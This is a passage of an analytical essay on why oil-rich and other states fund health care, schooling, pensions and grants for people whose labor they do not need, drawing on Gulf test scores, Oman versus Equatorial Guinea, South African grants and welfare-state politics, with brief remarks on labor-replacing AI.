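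A difference of 20 points corresponds to about a year of schooling, though the OECD warns against applying this mechanically to differences between countries. By that rough standard, Saudi pupils are about three years behind Spanish pupils in science. The Emirates match Norway in mathematics, but in science they only match Vietnam, which is many times poorer.

The averages for Qatar and the Emirates are a poor measure of how citizens perform, because more than half of the pupils there come from immigrant families. Many of these pupils attend private schools that their parents pay for. Dubai's private schools averaged 501 in reading, 511 in mathematics and 522 in science, according to Dubai Eye's *Dubai private schools rank among world's top 10 in PISA 2025*. Pupils in the rest of the Emirates must therefore have scored below the national average. In Saudi Arabia, only about 12 percent of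 pupils had an immigrant background in 2018, and they scored 36 points higher in reading than other pupils, according to the OECD's *Saudi Arabia* (2019).

Kuwait, which isn't in the PISA table, did even worse on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. Al-Abdulhadi reported in the Kuwait Times that Kuwaiti fourth graders scored 383 in mathematics in 2019, against 625 in Singapore. Kuwait has recently spent around 6 percent of GDP on education and Singapore less than 3 percent, so the government's unwillingness to pay probably doesn't explain Kuwait's low scores.

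Test scores in the Gulf have been rising while those in most rich countries have fallen. Qatar's science score rose from 349 in 2006 to 434 in 2025, according to the news agency ANBA. Part of this may be due to a changing mix of pupils, but it also fits a simpler explanation for the low scores, that mass schooling in the Gulf is recent. Most adults there could not read in the 1950s, and children whose grandparents never went to school tend to score lower everywhere. If that is the main cause, the gap should keep closing. Gulf rulers may also be improving schools now because they expect to need skilled workers when oil revenue declines.

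### Longer lives than test scores would suggest

The Gulf's health record is much better than its school record. Life expectancy in Qatar and the Emirates is within about two years of that in Norway and Singapore. The figures for Qatar and the Emirates probably overstate how good their health services are, because migrant workers have to pass a medical examination to enter and often go home when they become old or sick. Saudi Arabia is a better guide, since most of its residents are citizens. Life expectancy there was roughly 45 years around 1960 and is now 79.

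This took a small share of GDP. Qatar's public and private health spending together total about 3 percent, compared with about 17 percent in the United States. But Qatar's GDP is so large, and its population so young, that 3 percent, or around $2,000 per person, still pays for good hospitals.

Health may have improved faster than learning because a government can buy more of it from abroad. Vaccines and foreign surgeons can improve people's health with little effort on their part, but pupils taught by foreign teachers still have to do the learning themselves.

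### Guaranteed jobs and the reward for study

Pupils in the Gulf may learn less partly because they have less to gain from learning. Governments there have long treated a public job as almost a right of citizenship. In Kuwait and Qatar, roughly four in five working citizens work for the state, usually with better pay and shorter hours than private firms offer.

Suppose that the skills a student could gain by working hard at school would add $s$ to a yearly salary in a private firm and nothing to a salary in a ministry, which pays according to diplomas and years of service. If the student's chance of a ministry job is $g$, the expected reward for learning is

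$$(1-g)\,s.$$

If hard work at school adds 10,000 coins a year to pay in a private job but nothing in a ministry job, a student with a one-in-five chance of a ministry job can expect to gain 8,000 coins a year from working hard. A student with a nine-in-ten chance can expect to gain only 1,000. That student still needs the diploma, so it makes sense to stay in school and do just enough to pass. This would produce full classrooms, large education budgets and poor test results. Farzanegan and Thum attribute the poor quality of education in oil-dependent countries partly to this weaker demand for skills and partly to the quality of teachers. Guaranteed jobs may explain both, because teachers who have them are also paid whether or not their students learn.

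The gap between girls and boys offers some support for this explanation. In most of the world, boys do slightly better than girls in mathematics and about as well in science. In *An Analysis of the Gender Gap in GCC Educational Attainment*, Al-Ubaydli and Alsyoof (2025) found that girls in the six Gulf monarchies outscore boys by a wide margin across grades and subjects. The police and the army have traditionally hired many young men with modest grades but few women, so girls have had more reason to study. But boys and girls mostly attend separate public schools, and boys' schools often rely on foreign male teachers on short contracts. Worse teaching in boys' schools could explain the gap even if boys and girls were equally motivated.

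Weak learning in the Gulf is poor evidence of neglect, since a state that hires nearly every citizen who asks is still looking after its people. But pupils may learn little because the state doesn't need their work. A government funded by income tax could not afford to pay most of its workforce regardless of what they produced, so it would have to care whether they had learned anything. Kuwait's government can afford to because its money comes from oil. If labor-replacing AI had the same effect elsewhere, pupils might lose their reason to study long before governments lost their reasons to fund schools.

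### What the averages support

On average, oil states spend more per person on health and schooling than they probably would without oil, and people in many of them live much longer than their grandparents did. This doesn't fit the strongest version of the pessimistic argument, that states stop providing for people whose work they don't need. A weaker version has better support, because oil states seem to turn a given income into less schooling, and especially less learning, than countries that earned the same income through their people's work. It is uncertain how much of that shortfall comes from not needing people's labor, because many oil states also had a late start, a civil war or a ruler whom nobody could remove.

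Oil states also differ so much that their average is a poor guide to any one of them. Oman had almost no schools in 1970 and now enrolls nearly every child. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries but left much of its population without decent clinics.

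## Why some oil-rich states provide for their people and others do not

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, and both ruled as autocrats for decades. Neither needed much of his people's labor to get the resource money. Qaboos spent a good deal of it on clinics and schools, while Obiang spent very little on them. Eibl and Hertog (2023) argue in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers of oil states provide for the population when they face a *center-seeking movement*, an organized mass movement that aims to replace the central government rather than secede from it.

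### How far apart the two countries are

Eibl and Hertog report that deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. But the two sets of figures measure different things. The Omani ones closely match deaths before the first birthday in FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman*, a table of World Bank estimates. Equatorial Guinea's 109 matches deaths before the fifth birthday in UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea*. With the missing figures from FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* and UNICEF's *Oman*, the comparison for 2010 looks like this:

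| Deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Before age one | 9.5 | 75.1 |
| Before age five | 11.7 | 109.4 |

The gap is a little smaller than the mismatched figures suggest, but it is still enormous.

The year 1971 is also a poor starting point because Equatorial Guinea had no oil income then. Companies discovered oil there in 1991, when income was about $330 per person, according to Polity's *How Health and Education Pay the Price for Self-Dealing in Equatorial Guinea*. That year 118 of every 1,000 infants died, the same rate as in Oman in 1976. Nineteen years after those dates, the rate was 75 in Equatorial Guinea and 20 in Oman. Equatorial Guinea took 32 years to reach 49, a rate Oman got below in ten. Obiang's government also had the advantage of starting later, when vaccines were better and drugs were cheaper.

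Qaboos deserves only part of the credit for Oman's record. By the same estimates, infant mortality fell by 31 percent in the 1960s, before he took power, then by 47 percent in the 1970s and 64 percent in the 1980s. The early figures are rough, since hardly anyone in Oman was recording births, but they suggest that his government sped up a decline that had already begun.

Obiang's government had money, but in 2008 and 2011 it spent only 2 to 3 percent of its budget on health and education and about 80 percent on large construction projects, according to Human Rights Watch's *Equatorial Guinea* (2017). It was also building a new capital, Oyala, in the jungle. Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that Oyala would take up half of the 2016 budget.

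### When sharing pays

Eibl and Hertog assume that the ruler of an oil state would rather keep the money than spend it on health and education, because healthier workers add little to his revenue and educated ones may cause trouble. He spends it on citizens only if he might otherwise lose everything, and only certain threats are that serious.

The movement has to be organized well enough to last, since a ruler can wait out a week of riots. It also needs a mass following. Village clinics would not have protected Obiang from the foreign mercenaries who plotted to overthrow him in 2004. Finally, it has to want control of the central government. Separatists want their own state, so better services across the whole country are unlikely to win them over, and governments often punish separatist regions by withdrawing services.

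Oil money matters because a threatened ruler needs soldiers as well as public services. A poor government may have to choose between a new battalion and new schools, while an oil-rich one can pay for both without taxing its wealthy supporters.

The following illustration, which is not Eibl and Hertog's own, shows why the ruler needs both the fear and the money. Let $K$ be the money he has left after paying the army and $C$ the cost of decent services. His chance of being overthrown is $p$ without the services and $q$ with them, and he gets nothing if he falls. Services pay for themselves when

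$$(p-q)\,K > (1-q)\,C.$$

Suppose the ruler has $K$ = 1,000 million coins and services cost $C$ = 200 million. If services cut the chance of overthrow from 30 percent to 5 percent, the left side is 250 million and the right side is 190 million, so he provides them. If he has only 400 million coins, the left side falls to 100 million and he doesn't. In a calm country, where services would cut the risk only from 5 percent to 1 percent, even a ruler with 1,000 million coins doesn't provide them.

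By this calculation, rulers have reason to provide services even if nobody works, but only if people could threaten their rule and services reduce that threat. Better surveillance would weaken this motive, just as it would weaken the motive for teaching obedience.

### Three schools in Oman

Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, was no more generous after oil exports began. He feared debt and thought schools encouraged revolt, telling British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." He stalled the few health and education projects he had begun and ignored British advisers who urged him to do more. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

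A rebellion had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. Its aims were regional at first, but in 1968 its leaders adopted Marxism and set out to liberate all of Oman and its neighbors. Their followers cared less about Marxism than about hunger, oppression and seeing other Gulf populations grow richer. In 1969 a second movement began to organize young people in the rest of Oman. After it attacked the armed forces there in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers decided to depose Said, and did so that July.

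Within days, the new government announced plans for schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils in Oman rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Government spending more than doubled, to 46 million rials in 1971, but this was only 92 percent of revenue, so the government did not have to cut military spending. Even in 1975, after oil prices had soared, defense and security took 45 percent of a budget of more than 500 million rials. By 1976 the army had defeated the rebels, with help from Iran.

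The timing is good evidence for the argument, because the first decisions came before oil prices rose sharply. Confidential British reports also say Qaboos was convinced that rapid development would secure his throne. Eibl and Hertog think these reports are credible, since diplomats who had complained freely about his father had no reason to flatter him. However, British officials had for years been recommending development as a way to counter revolution, and Qaboos may have told them what they wanted to hear.

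Said is harder for the theory to explain. He had the same oil and faced the same rebels as his son, but for five years he responded only with soldiers. So a threat doesn't guarantee that a ruler will provide for his people. In Oman, the threat worked because it frightened other members of the elite into replacing a ruler who refused to provide.

In the *Supplementary materials* to their article, Eibl and Hertog describe Arab nationalist unrest in all the Gulf monarchies besides Oman between the 1930s and the 1960s. In Kuwait, which had barely 200,000 people, a 1958 rally for the union of Egypt and Syria reportedly drew 20,000 school students. In 1962 Crown Prince Faisal of Saudi Arabia promised political reforms along with better education and health care, but he delivered only the education and health care. By 1964 Bahrain was spending more than half of its budget on health and education.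 These cases support the argument, but because every Gulf monarchy had unrest, they can't show whether a calm one would have spent less.

The leftist movement that had prompted Oman's welfare provision had practically vanished by the late 1970s, but the state kept expanding its schools and hospitals. Eibl and Hertog attribute this to the difficulty of taking benefits away, since cuts would give a new opposition something to rally around. Oman's rulers may also have still feared rebellion. When Omanis protested over jobs and corruption in 2011, Qaboos responded within days by promising 50,000 new jobs and a monthly payment for job seekers.

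### The same test around the world

To test whether the pattern holds outside the Gulf, Eibl and Hertog used expert ratings of how seriously anti-government movements threatened each regime from 1950 onward. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person in oil rents.

Their main method, generalized synthetic control, estimates how a threatened country would have developed without the threat. It identifies the trends shared by countries without such movements, measures how closely the threatened country followed those trends before its movement appeared, and assumes that this relationship would have continued. Suppose secondary enrollment rises by 10 percentage points over 15 years in countries without such movements, and that enrollment in the threatened country used to rise half as fast as in those countries. The method predicts that enrollment there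 would have risen by 5 points without the threat. If it actually rises by 20, the method attributes the other 15 to the threat.

The table shows the average estimated effects, with enrollment in percentage points. The equality scores run from 0, when at least three-quarters of people lack decent basic schooling or health care, to 4, when almost nobody lacks it.

| Movement and country | Secondary enrollment | Primary enrollment | Education equality | Health equality |
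|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center-seeking, oil-rich | +15.0 | +9.7 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Center-seeking, oil-poor | −0.5 | −5.9 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Separatist, oil-rich | +0.4 | −8.9 | +0.36 | +0.06 |
| Separatist, oil-poor | −5.5 | +11.5 | −0.12 | +0.05 |

Only oil-rich states with center-seeking movements improved on all four measures, as the theory predicts. The 15-point gain in secondary enrollment is large, and it is the most convincing schooling result because secondary schools are expensive and foreign donors seldom paid for them.

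The other results fit the theory less well. Under the theory, separatist movements should not improve education equality in oil-rich states, but the estimated gain there is larger than the gain from center-seeking movements. Primary enrollment rose most in poor states with separatists, where it should have fallen. Eibl and Hertog put little weight on the primary figures, partly because many countries were already close to full enrollment. The samples are also small. The estimate for primary enrollment in poor states with separatists comes from four countries, and even the gain of 15 points comes from nine.

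A second method compares changes in threatened and unthreatened countries and lets the effect vary with oil income. Its results also show that center-seeking movements raised secondary enrollment more where oil income was higher. For a country with Oman's oil income, the coefficients imply a gain of about 8 points, roughly half the first method's estimate. There was no clear pattern for primary schools.

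Movements do not appear at random, either. Neglect may provoke them, and oil may encourage people to demand a share. They may also be more common where schooling was about to expand anyway, since those countries could have had more students, who often join such movements. Eibl and Hertog found that the threatened countries had not been improving faster than the others before the movements appeared, which makes this last explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

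The effect also seems to depend on what the movement wants. Eibl and Hertog found a clear effect for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for religious or far-right ones, though there were few of these. They also did not find the effect when they replaced oil rents with income from minerals or foreign aid. These sums were much smaller, so the test was weak, and it remains unclear whether the effect would hold for other kinds of revenue that require little labor.

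### When a threatened ruler cuts services instead

Some formal models predict that an oil-rich ruler will respond to a threat by providing less. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, public services help people to organize as well as to work. The ruler's revenue is

$$R + N\,r\,f(g),$$

where $R$ is income from oil or aid, $N$ the number of people, $r$ the tax rate and $f(g)$ what each person produces when the level of public services is $g$. A ruler who lives on taxes loses revenue by cutting $g$. One who lives on $R$ loses almost nothing, and people who can't meet, read the news or travel are less likely to overthrow him.

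The ruler also hands out private rewards, such as cash and contracts, to the $W$ supporters he can't do without. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that people value each extra unit of services or rewards less than the one before. If nobody's work adds to revenue and no revolt threatens, their equations then reduce to

$$\frac{\text{spending on public services}}{\text{spending on private rewards}} = \frac{W}{c},$$

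where $c$ is what a unit of services costs for the whole country, compared with a unit of private rewards for one supporter. Say that $c$ is 100,000. A ruler who depends on 1,000 people spends one coin on services for every hundred he spends on rewards. A government that depends on a million people spends ten coins on services for every coin of rewards, because bribing a million people is expensive. So even with the labor motive gone, the model predicts generous provision wherever a government needs the support of many people.

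Norway fits this prediction. It had competitive elections, a capable civil service and national social insurance before it began producing oil in 1971, and its government shared the oil money without pressure from a revolutionary movement. But taxes still pay for most of Norway's budget, so its example can't show whether voters could protect provision in a country that didn't need their work.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Where unrest was growing and the ruler depended on very few supporters, extra oil or aid income worth 10 percent of GDP was followed five years later by a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation in their index of public goods. The index combines civil liberties, radio ownership, large strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue, but does not include clinics or schools. They note that public health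 does little to help people organize.

A threatened ruler can therefore close newspapers while opening hospitals. Qaboos allowed no political parties, and Eibl and Hertog found that repression increased after every type of threat, in both oil-rich and oil-poor states. The two theories differ mainly on schools, as Said and his son Qaboos did. Said expected pupils to become rebels, while Qaboos apparently thought young people without schools were more dangerous. The rulers in Paglayan's study, who built schools after civil wars, also saw education as protection against revolt.

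Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, present a model in which transferring a large part of the oil wealth can prevent conflict but transferring a small part can trigger it. If the model is right, a ruler who can't afford to share much of the wealth has a reason to share none.

Equatorial Guinea roughly fits both theories. Obiang had oil, depended on a small circle, and faced plots but no mass movement comparable to Oman's. His uncle's dictatorship in the 1970s had killed or driven out perhaps a third of the population, including many of the educated people who might have led such a movement. But we can't tell from a single country which of these circumstances mattered.

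### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Getting work done doesn't seem to be the main reason Gulf states provide health care and schooling, because citizens receive more than the migrants who do most of the private-sector work. Foreigners hold nearly all private-sector jobs in Qatar and the Emirates and about four in five in Saudi Arabia. Citizens get free schools and hospitals, help with housing and often a government job. Migrants usually rely on insurance from an employer or pay fees, and the lowest-paid workers generally can't bring their families.

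Migrants' work is valuable to the Gulf but doesn't give its governments a reason to invest in the migrants themselves, so this is weaker evidence against the labor motive than it looks. A construction worker from Nepal arrives as an adult, after his family and the Nepali state have paid to raise and school him. He may work in the Gulf for five years rather than 40. In the village example, each schooled worker added 100 coins a year to the elite's profits, so a worker who stayed five years would add 500, while the school cost 10,000. Gulf states don't tax wages, so the treasury would collect nothing directly from his higher pay. It makes more sense to treat a fever that would keep him off the site than to educate him.

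Needing labor does much less to make a state pay for health and education when the state can import healthy, trained adults and send them home again. It does not have to raise or educate these workers because others have already done so, and it can easily replace any who get sick.

Migrants' work has given them little bargaining power. Their right to stay has traditionally depended on their employer, although several states have loosened this rule. Governments have also deported workers for striking. Citizens are harder to deport, and they have relatives in the army and the ministries. Their grandparents' protests are also part of the reason the benefits exist.

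Eibl observes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the Gulf regimes with abundant resources and little labor have all built generous welfare systems. One reason may be that they have so few citizens to pay for. Qatar has roughly 350,000 citizens, so its gas revenue per citizen is many times its revenue per resident. Rulers can also decide who counts as a citizen. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage, though it promised that many would keep their benefits.

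Fear of infection sometimes leads Gulf states to provide for migrants as well as citizens. In March 2020 Saudi Arabia offered free Covid-19 treatment to everyone in the country, including people there illegally. For most other services, the Gulf's division between citizens and migrants suggests that political membership matters more than productivity. But citizens' claims are expensive to honor, and rulers may reconsider them once oil money starts to run short.

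### Preparing for less oil money

The Saudi government began to talk much more about its citizens' skills when its oil income fell. The price of oil dropped from above $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in January 2016. That April the government published Vision 2030, a plan to depend less on oil, and in 2021 it added a program to prepare citizens for the labor market from kindergarten onward. It has pushed private firms to hire more Saudis, taught English from the first grade, and introduced lessons on artificial intelligence in every grade from the 2025–26 school year. Unemployment among Saudis fell from about 12 percent in 2016 to about 7 percent in late 2024, and many more women took jobs.

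The labor motive would predict this, and Saudi science scores have been rising. Oman, which has smaller reserves, adopted a long-term plan for a skilled, less oil-dependent economy in 1995, two decades before Saudi Arabia did. In 2025 it passed the Gulf's first personal income tax, which is due to start in 2028. The tax applies only to high incomes, but it will give the government at least a small direct stake in what some people earn.

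The Saudi government has emphasized skills but has not increased its education budget. It planned to spend about 200 billion riyals on education in 2017 and about the same in 2025, although prices and the population had grown. In 2016 it tightened the rules for its large program of scholarships abroad. When oil income falls, skills become more valuable to a government, but it has less money to pay for them.

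The reforms also have a political explanation. Most Saudis are under 35, and the state can no longer offer nearly all of them a comfortable job in a ministry. Training them for private work is a less expensive way to keep them content, which may explain some of the new interest in skills. The economic and political motives would be easier to separate if Saudi Arabia found another source of income that needed few workers. It is looking for one, and in 2025 it set up a state-owned company, Humain, to build data centers and sell AI services. If such companies replaced the lost oil income, the government would have less economic reason to worry about pupils' mathematics, but it would still have just as many young people to keep content.

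Equatorial Guinea shows that the prospect of losing oil income is not enough to make a government invest in people. Its output has been falling for more than a decade, but spending on health, education and social protection was only around 2 percent of GDP, according to the World Bank's *From Wealth to Inclusion* (2025). Public spending on health alone was 0.7 percent, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Country Economic Memorandum 2025* (2025). The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025* (2025) reports that average schooling rose from 5.9 years in 2019 to about 8 in 2022. The increase is probably not entirely real, because an average for all adults normally takes decades to rise by two years. Poverty increased from 58.1 percent in 2022 to 61 percent in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea*. President Obiang made his son vice president, so the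 family presumably expected to be ruling when the oil ran out, but it spent little on preparing the population.

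## People whom states support without needing their work

States without oil also support many people whose work they don't need. Every rich country pays pensions to people who will never work again, and in South Africa more people receive a government grant than have a job. Taxpayers, most of whom work, cover most of the cost. In most rich countries, retired people get more public money than any other age group, though they would get very little if states supported people only because they needed their labor.

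### Pensions and health care for the old

OECD governments spend an average of 8.1 percent of GDP on cash pensions for old people and survivors, according to the OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions*, which uses mostly 2021 data. That is 17.7 percent of all government spending, and more than twice what these countries spend on schools below university level. Pension spending was 6.7 percent of GDP in 2000. Greece and Italy spend about 16 percent of GDP, while Iceland and Ireland spend less than 3 percent. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* gives a broader figure of 9.4 percent of GDP for 2023, which includes long-term care but leaves out the United States and several other members.

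Old people also use a lot of health care. The OECD's *Expenditure by disease, age and gender* (2016) calls age a major determinant of health spending. The US government estimates that in 2020 Americans aged 65 and over made up about 17 percent of the population and accounted for about 37 percent of personal health care spending. In Japan, where nearly 30 percent of people are that old, they account for about 60 percent.

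Pensions are weaker evidence against the labor motive than their size suggests, because most of them are part of what people earn by working. A state that stopped paying retired miners would have trouble persuading working miners to keep contributing. New Zealand's public pension, which costs about 5 percent of GDP, is a better test. It goes to nearly everyone over 65 who has lived in the country long enough, and a retired surgeon gets no more than someone who never had a job. But almost every voter in New Zealand expects to be old one day, so workers who fund even this pension are partly paying for their own retirement.

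### People who will never work

Some people with severe disabilities have never worked and never will, and their care can cost more than most workers earn. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which began in 2013, spent about A$46 billion in 2024–25 on roughly 740,000 people, or more than A$60,000 each. Round-the-clock care can cost several hundred thousand dollars a year per person. Both main parties supported the scheme, and parliament raised an income tax levy to help pay for it. The government commission that proposed it predicted that more disabled people and their relatives would find jobs, but that can't justify round-the-clock care for someone who will never work. Voters seem to have supported the scheme mostly out of sympathy, and because anyone can have a disabled child or be disabled in a car accident.

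Instead of supporting psychiatric patients and disabled people, Nazi Germany gassed about 70,000 of them between January 1940 and August 1941, in a program later known as T4. For years, the regime had used propaganda to tell Germans how much such people cost. The forms doctors used to select victims asked what work each patient could do, and historians who studied the surviving files found that patients who did useful work in the institution were much more likely to be spared.

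In a sermon on August 3, 1941, Bishop Clemens von Galen warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and soldiers who came home disabled would be in danger too. Hitler stopped the gassings three weeks later. Historians disagree about how much the sermon mattered, since the program had already reached its target and staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war. Galen's argument gives productive people a selfish reason to defend unproductive ones, but only if they expect to need the same protection.

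### Grants in South Africa

In South Africa, about three in five working-age adults had no job in the third quarter of 2026. The unemployment rate was 33.7 percent, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026), and it has been above 20 percent for at least 25 years. About 16.8 million people had jobs, 8.6 million were unemployed, and another 17 million were outside the labor force, including students, people looking after their families and 3.7 million who had given up looking for work.

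South Africa's main grants, for children, old people and people with disabilities, reach about 17.8 million people, according to GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026). About 8 million more get the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, which is for working-age adults with almost no income (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). The budget for all grants in 2026/27 is R289.8 billion, roughly 3.5 percent of GDP.

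The need for labor does not explain the growth of South Africa's social grants well. Parliament created an old-age pension in 1928 that excluded Black Africans. They became eligible in 1944 at a much lower rate, and the rates became equal only in 1993, a year before the first election in which all adults could vote. In 1998 the new government introduced the Child Support Grant, replacing a benefit that had hardly reached Black children. The mines cut hundreds of thousands of jobs in these years, so state support for poor Black families grew as the economy's need for their labor shrank.

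Pensions also support people who don't qualify for them. A pensioner at a protest in October 2026 told GroundUp that old people use the money to feed adult children who can't find jobs. Pension money may help younger children too. In a 2003 study, the economist Esther Duflo found that girls who lived with a woman receiving the pension were better nourished than similar girls who didn't. She found little effect on boys, and none when a man received the pension.

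The government has been much less generous to healthy adults of working age. It introduced the SRD grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 lockdown, and let it lapse in April 2021. That July, after a court jailed former president Jacob Zuma, more than 350 people died in riots and looting. Later that month, President Cyril Ramaphosa announced that the grant would return. Campaigners had already been asking for its return, and a new wave of Covid-19 was another reason, but fear of more riots probably contributed to the decision.

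The government has since extended the grant several times, most recently to March 2028. It pays R370 a month, about what a farm worker on the minimum wage earns in 12 hours, while the old-age pension is more than six times as high. According to Damons, when the social development department proposed a permanent replacement in 2024, the cabinet sent the draft back and asked for stronger links to employment. Ministers apparently still think the recipients ought to be working, even though the economy has not had jobs for them in decades.

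### A rightful share, or nothing

The anthropologist James Ferguson sees the South African grants as the beginning of a different kind of welfare state. In *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), he points out that teaching a man to fish does little good if the fishing industry already has more fishermen than it needs. He says European welfare states insured workers against losing their wages, and assumed that most people would have wages. Southern African states increasingly give cash to people who may never have a steady job. Ferguson thinks the best justification for this is that citizens could claim a rightful share of the country's wealth, rather than charity or payment for work. They would be entitled to it simply because they belong to the country, much as shareholders receive dividends without working for the company.

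Ferguson's account is more a proposal than a description of how the South African government thinks. When he was writing, the grants went to children, old people and people with disabilities, whom few governments expect to work. Since 2020 the SRD grant has covered the group he was most concerned about, but R370 a month is a small share. His account does explain why such grants are politically possible in South Africa, where people who were long denied citizenship can now vote and many of them regard the country's mineral wealth as theirs.

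Li (2009) asks in *To Make Live or Let Die?* who would keep people alive if nobody could profit from their work. In parts of Asia, plantations and other projects had taken the land of many rural people, and there were too few factory jobs to absorb them. In Li's view, employers do not need these people even as a reserve for later, and so lose nothing if they die young. In India, activists, courts and left-wing parties had pushed the state into food programs by invoking a right to food. In Indonesia, the army and its allies had destroyed the organized left by killing about half a million people in 1965–66, and Li argues that the rural poor therefore had hardly anyone to defend them.

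Both countries have since done more. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles about two-thirds of the population to subsidized grain, which the government now gives away free. About a third of young children there are still stunted, so aid that keeps people alive does not necessarily keep them healthy. Indonesia set up national health insurance in 2014 and pays cash to about 10 million poor families, although its left never recovered. States can therefore provide for surplus people without a strong left. Indonesia has held competitive elections since 1999, and presidents seeking votes may have done much of what Li expected a mass movement to do. But Indonesia's economy has also grown, and its government may regard poor children as future workers.

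### East Germany after the factories closed

East Germany lost about a third of its jobs within a few years of the fall of the Berlin Wall. Its factories could not compete once they had to charge West German prices and pay wages in West German marks, and most industrial jobs disappeared. But after unification in 1990, East Germans joined the West German pension, unemployment and health insurance systems. Western taxpayers and insurance contributors sent several percent of their region's GDP east every year.

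In 1990, life expectancy in eastern Germany was nearly three years lower than in the west for women and about three and a half years lower for men. The gap for women had almost closed by about 2010, but eastern men still live a little over a year less than western men. Demographers at the Max Planck Institute in Rostock estimated that each additional euro of yearly public spending per person was associated with about three more hours of life. This is only a correlation, and East Germans also got cleaner air, safer cars and fresh fruit in winter, so pensions and hospitals explain only part of the gain.

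Russia lost a smaller share of its jobs, but its government often paid pensions and wages months late, and its hospitals ran short of drugs. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, to under 58. Alcohol caused a large part of this fall, so the comparison doesn't measure how much state support affects health. But it suggests that a population can lose jobs on a huge scale and still become healthier if someone keeps paying for its care.

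West Germany had good reasons to pay. East Germans could vote in the same elections, and if life at home became too hard, they could move to Munich or Hamburg and claim benefits there. Most importantly, the West had four times as many people and most of them were working. If machines had replaced workers everywhere, there would be no neighboring workforce like this to draw on, though the machines might produce more than West Germans did.

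### Why benefits are hard to take away

Once a program exists, the people who benefit from it will defend it. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson asked why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who both wanted much smaller welfare states, cut so little. Pierson argued that the politics of cutting a program differ from the politics of creating one. Introducing a pension wins a government votes, but cutting it angers voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. Unions and left-wing parties may be needed to create a program, but pensioners, patients and nurses can protect it afterwards.

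Pensions are hard to cut partly because each pensioner would lose more than each taxpayer would gain. Suppose a government could save 900 million coins a year by cutting a million pensions by 900 coins each, and return the money to 9 million taxpayers, who would get 100 coins each. If people change their vote or join a protest only when they stand to gain or lose at least 300 coins, the million pensioners will fight the cut and no taxpayer will fight for it.

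If 1,000 owners of AI companies paid for the same pensions instead, the cut would be worth 900,000 coins a year to each of them, enough to justify hiring lobbyists. The pensioners would still outnumber them by a thousand to one, but that would help only where the outcome depends on how many people are on each side. Lock-in works best when a program's cost is spread across so many people that they hardly notice it, and labor-replacing AI could concentrate that cost on a few people who watch it closely.

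American pensions are good evidence for Pierson's theory. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell showed that older Americans became the country's most active voters as Social Security, the public pension, grew. Richer people do more in most kinds of political activity, but poorer pensioners were more active than richer ones on Social Security, presumably because they depended on it more. They wrote to Congress in large numbers when politicians threatened it. Retired people can't strike, so their ability to protect their pensions depends little on anyone needing their work.

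Other benefits have been much easier to cut. In 2003 the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme compared sickness, work-injury and unemployment insurance in 18 rich countries between 1975 and 1995, measuring how much of a typical worker's wage each scheme replaced. They found large cuts in several countries, above all in Britain, where total social spending had barely fallen, partly because more people were unemployed and claiming benefits. Major cuts were also much less likely under left-wing governments, so class politics still mattered. In 1996 the United States abolished its main cash program for poor families with children. Its recipients were mostly single mothers, who were badly organized and unpopular with other voters, and few politicians feared them. The share of poor families with children receiving cash assistance fell from about two-thirds before the change to about a fifth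 by 2020.

Governments can also cut programs without anyone voting on it. The SRD grant has risen from R350 to R370 since 2020, but prices have risen so much more that it buys roughly a fifth less. With pensions, governments usually cut the benefits of people who are still young. The OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure* reports that later pension ages and legislated cuts to future retirees' pensions, at least relative to wages, are helping to limit the growth in spending. Today's pensioners mostly keep what they have, as Pierson would expect. But this means lock-in protects current recipients better than it protects the program, and enough small cuts over time could leave little of it.

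Any government that stopped needing workers would already have these programs and people who defend them. That would give state support some protection at first, though probably less for people who had recently lost their jobs and did not yet have a program of their own.

### Rights on paper

Many constitutions promise health care and education. In *Rights without Resources* (2017), the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg used data on nearly 200 constitutions and found no meaningful increase in government spending on health or education after countries adopted a right to it, compared with countries that had not.

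A right could still change who benefits without changing total spending. In 2002 South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine, a cheap drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies, generally available in public hospitals. The decision saved many lives but would hardly show in a health budget. Courts in Brazil, by contrast, have ordered the state to buy expensive drugs for individual patients, many of whom could afford a lawyer, and the money may have come from clinics for the poor. Countries also tend to write new constitutions after a war or a revolution, when they have little money to spend, which could hide a small effect of these rights on spending.

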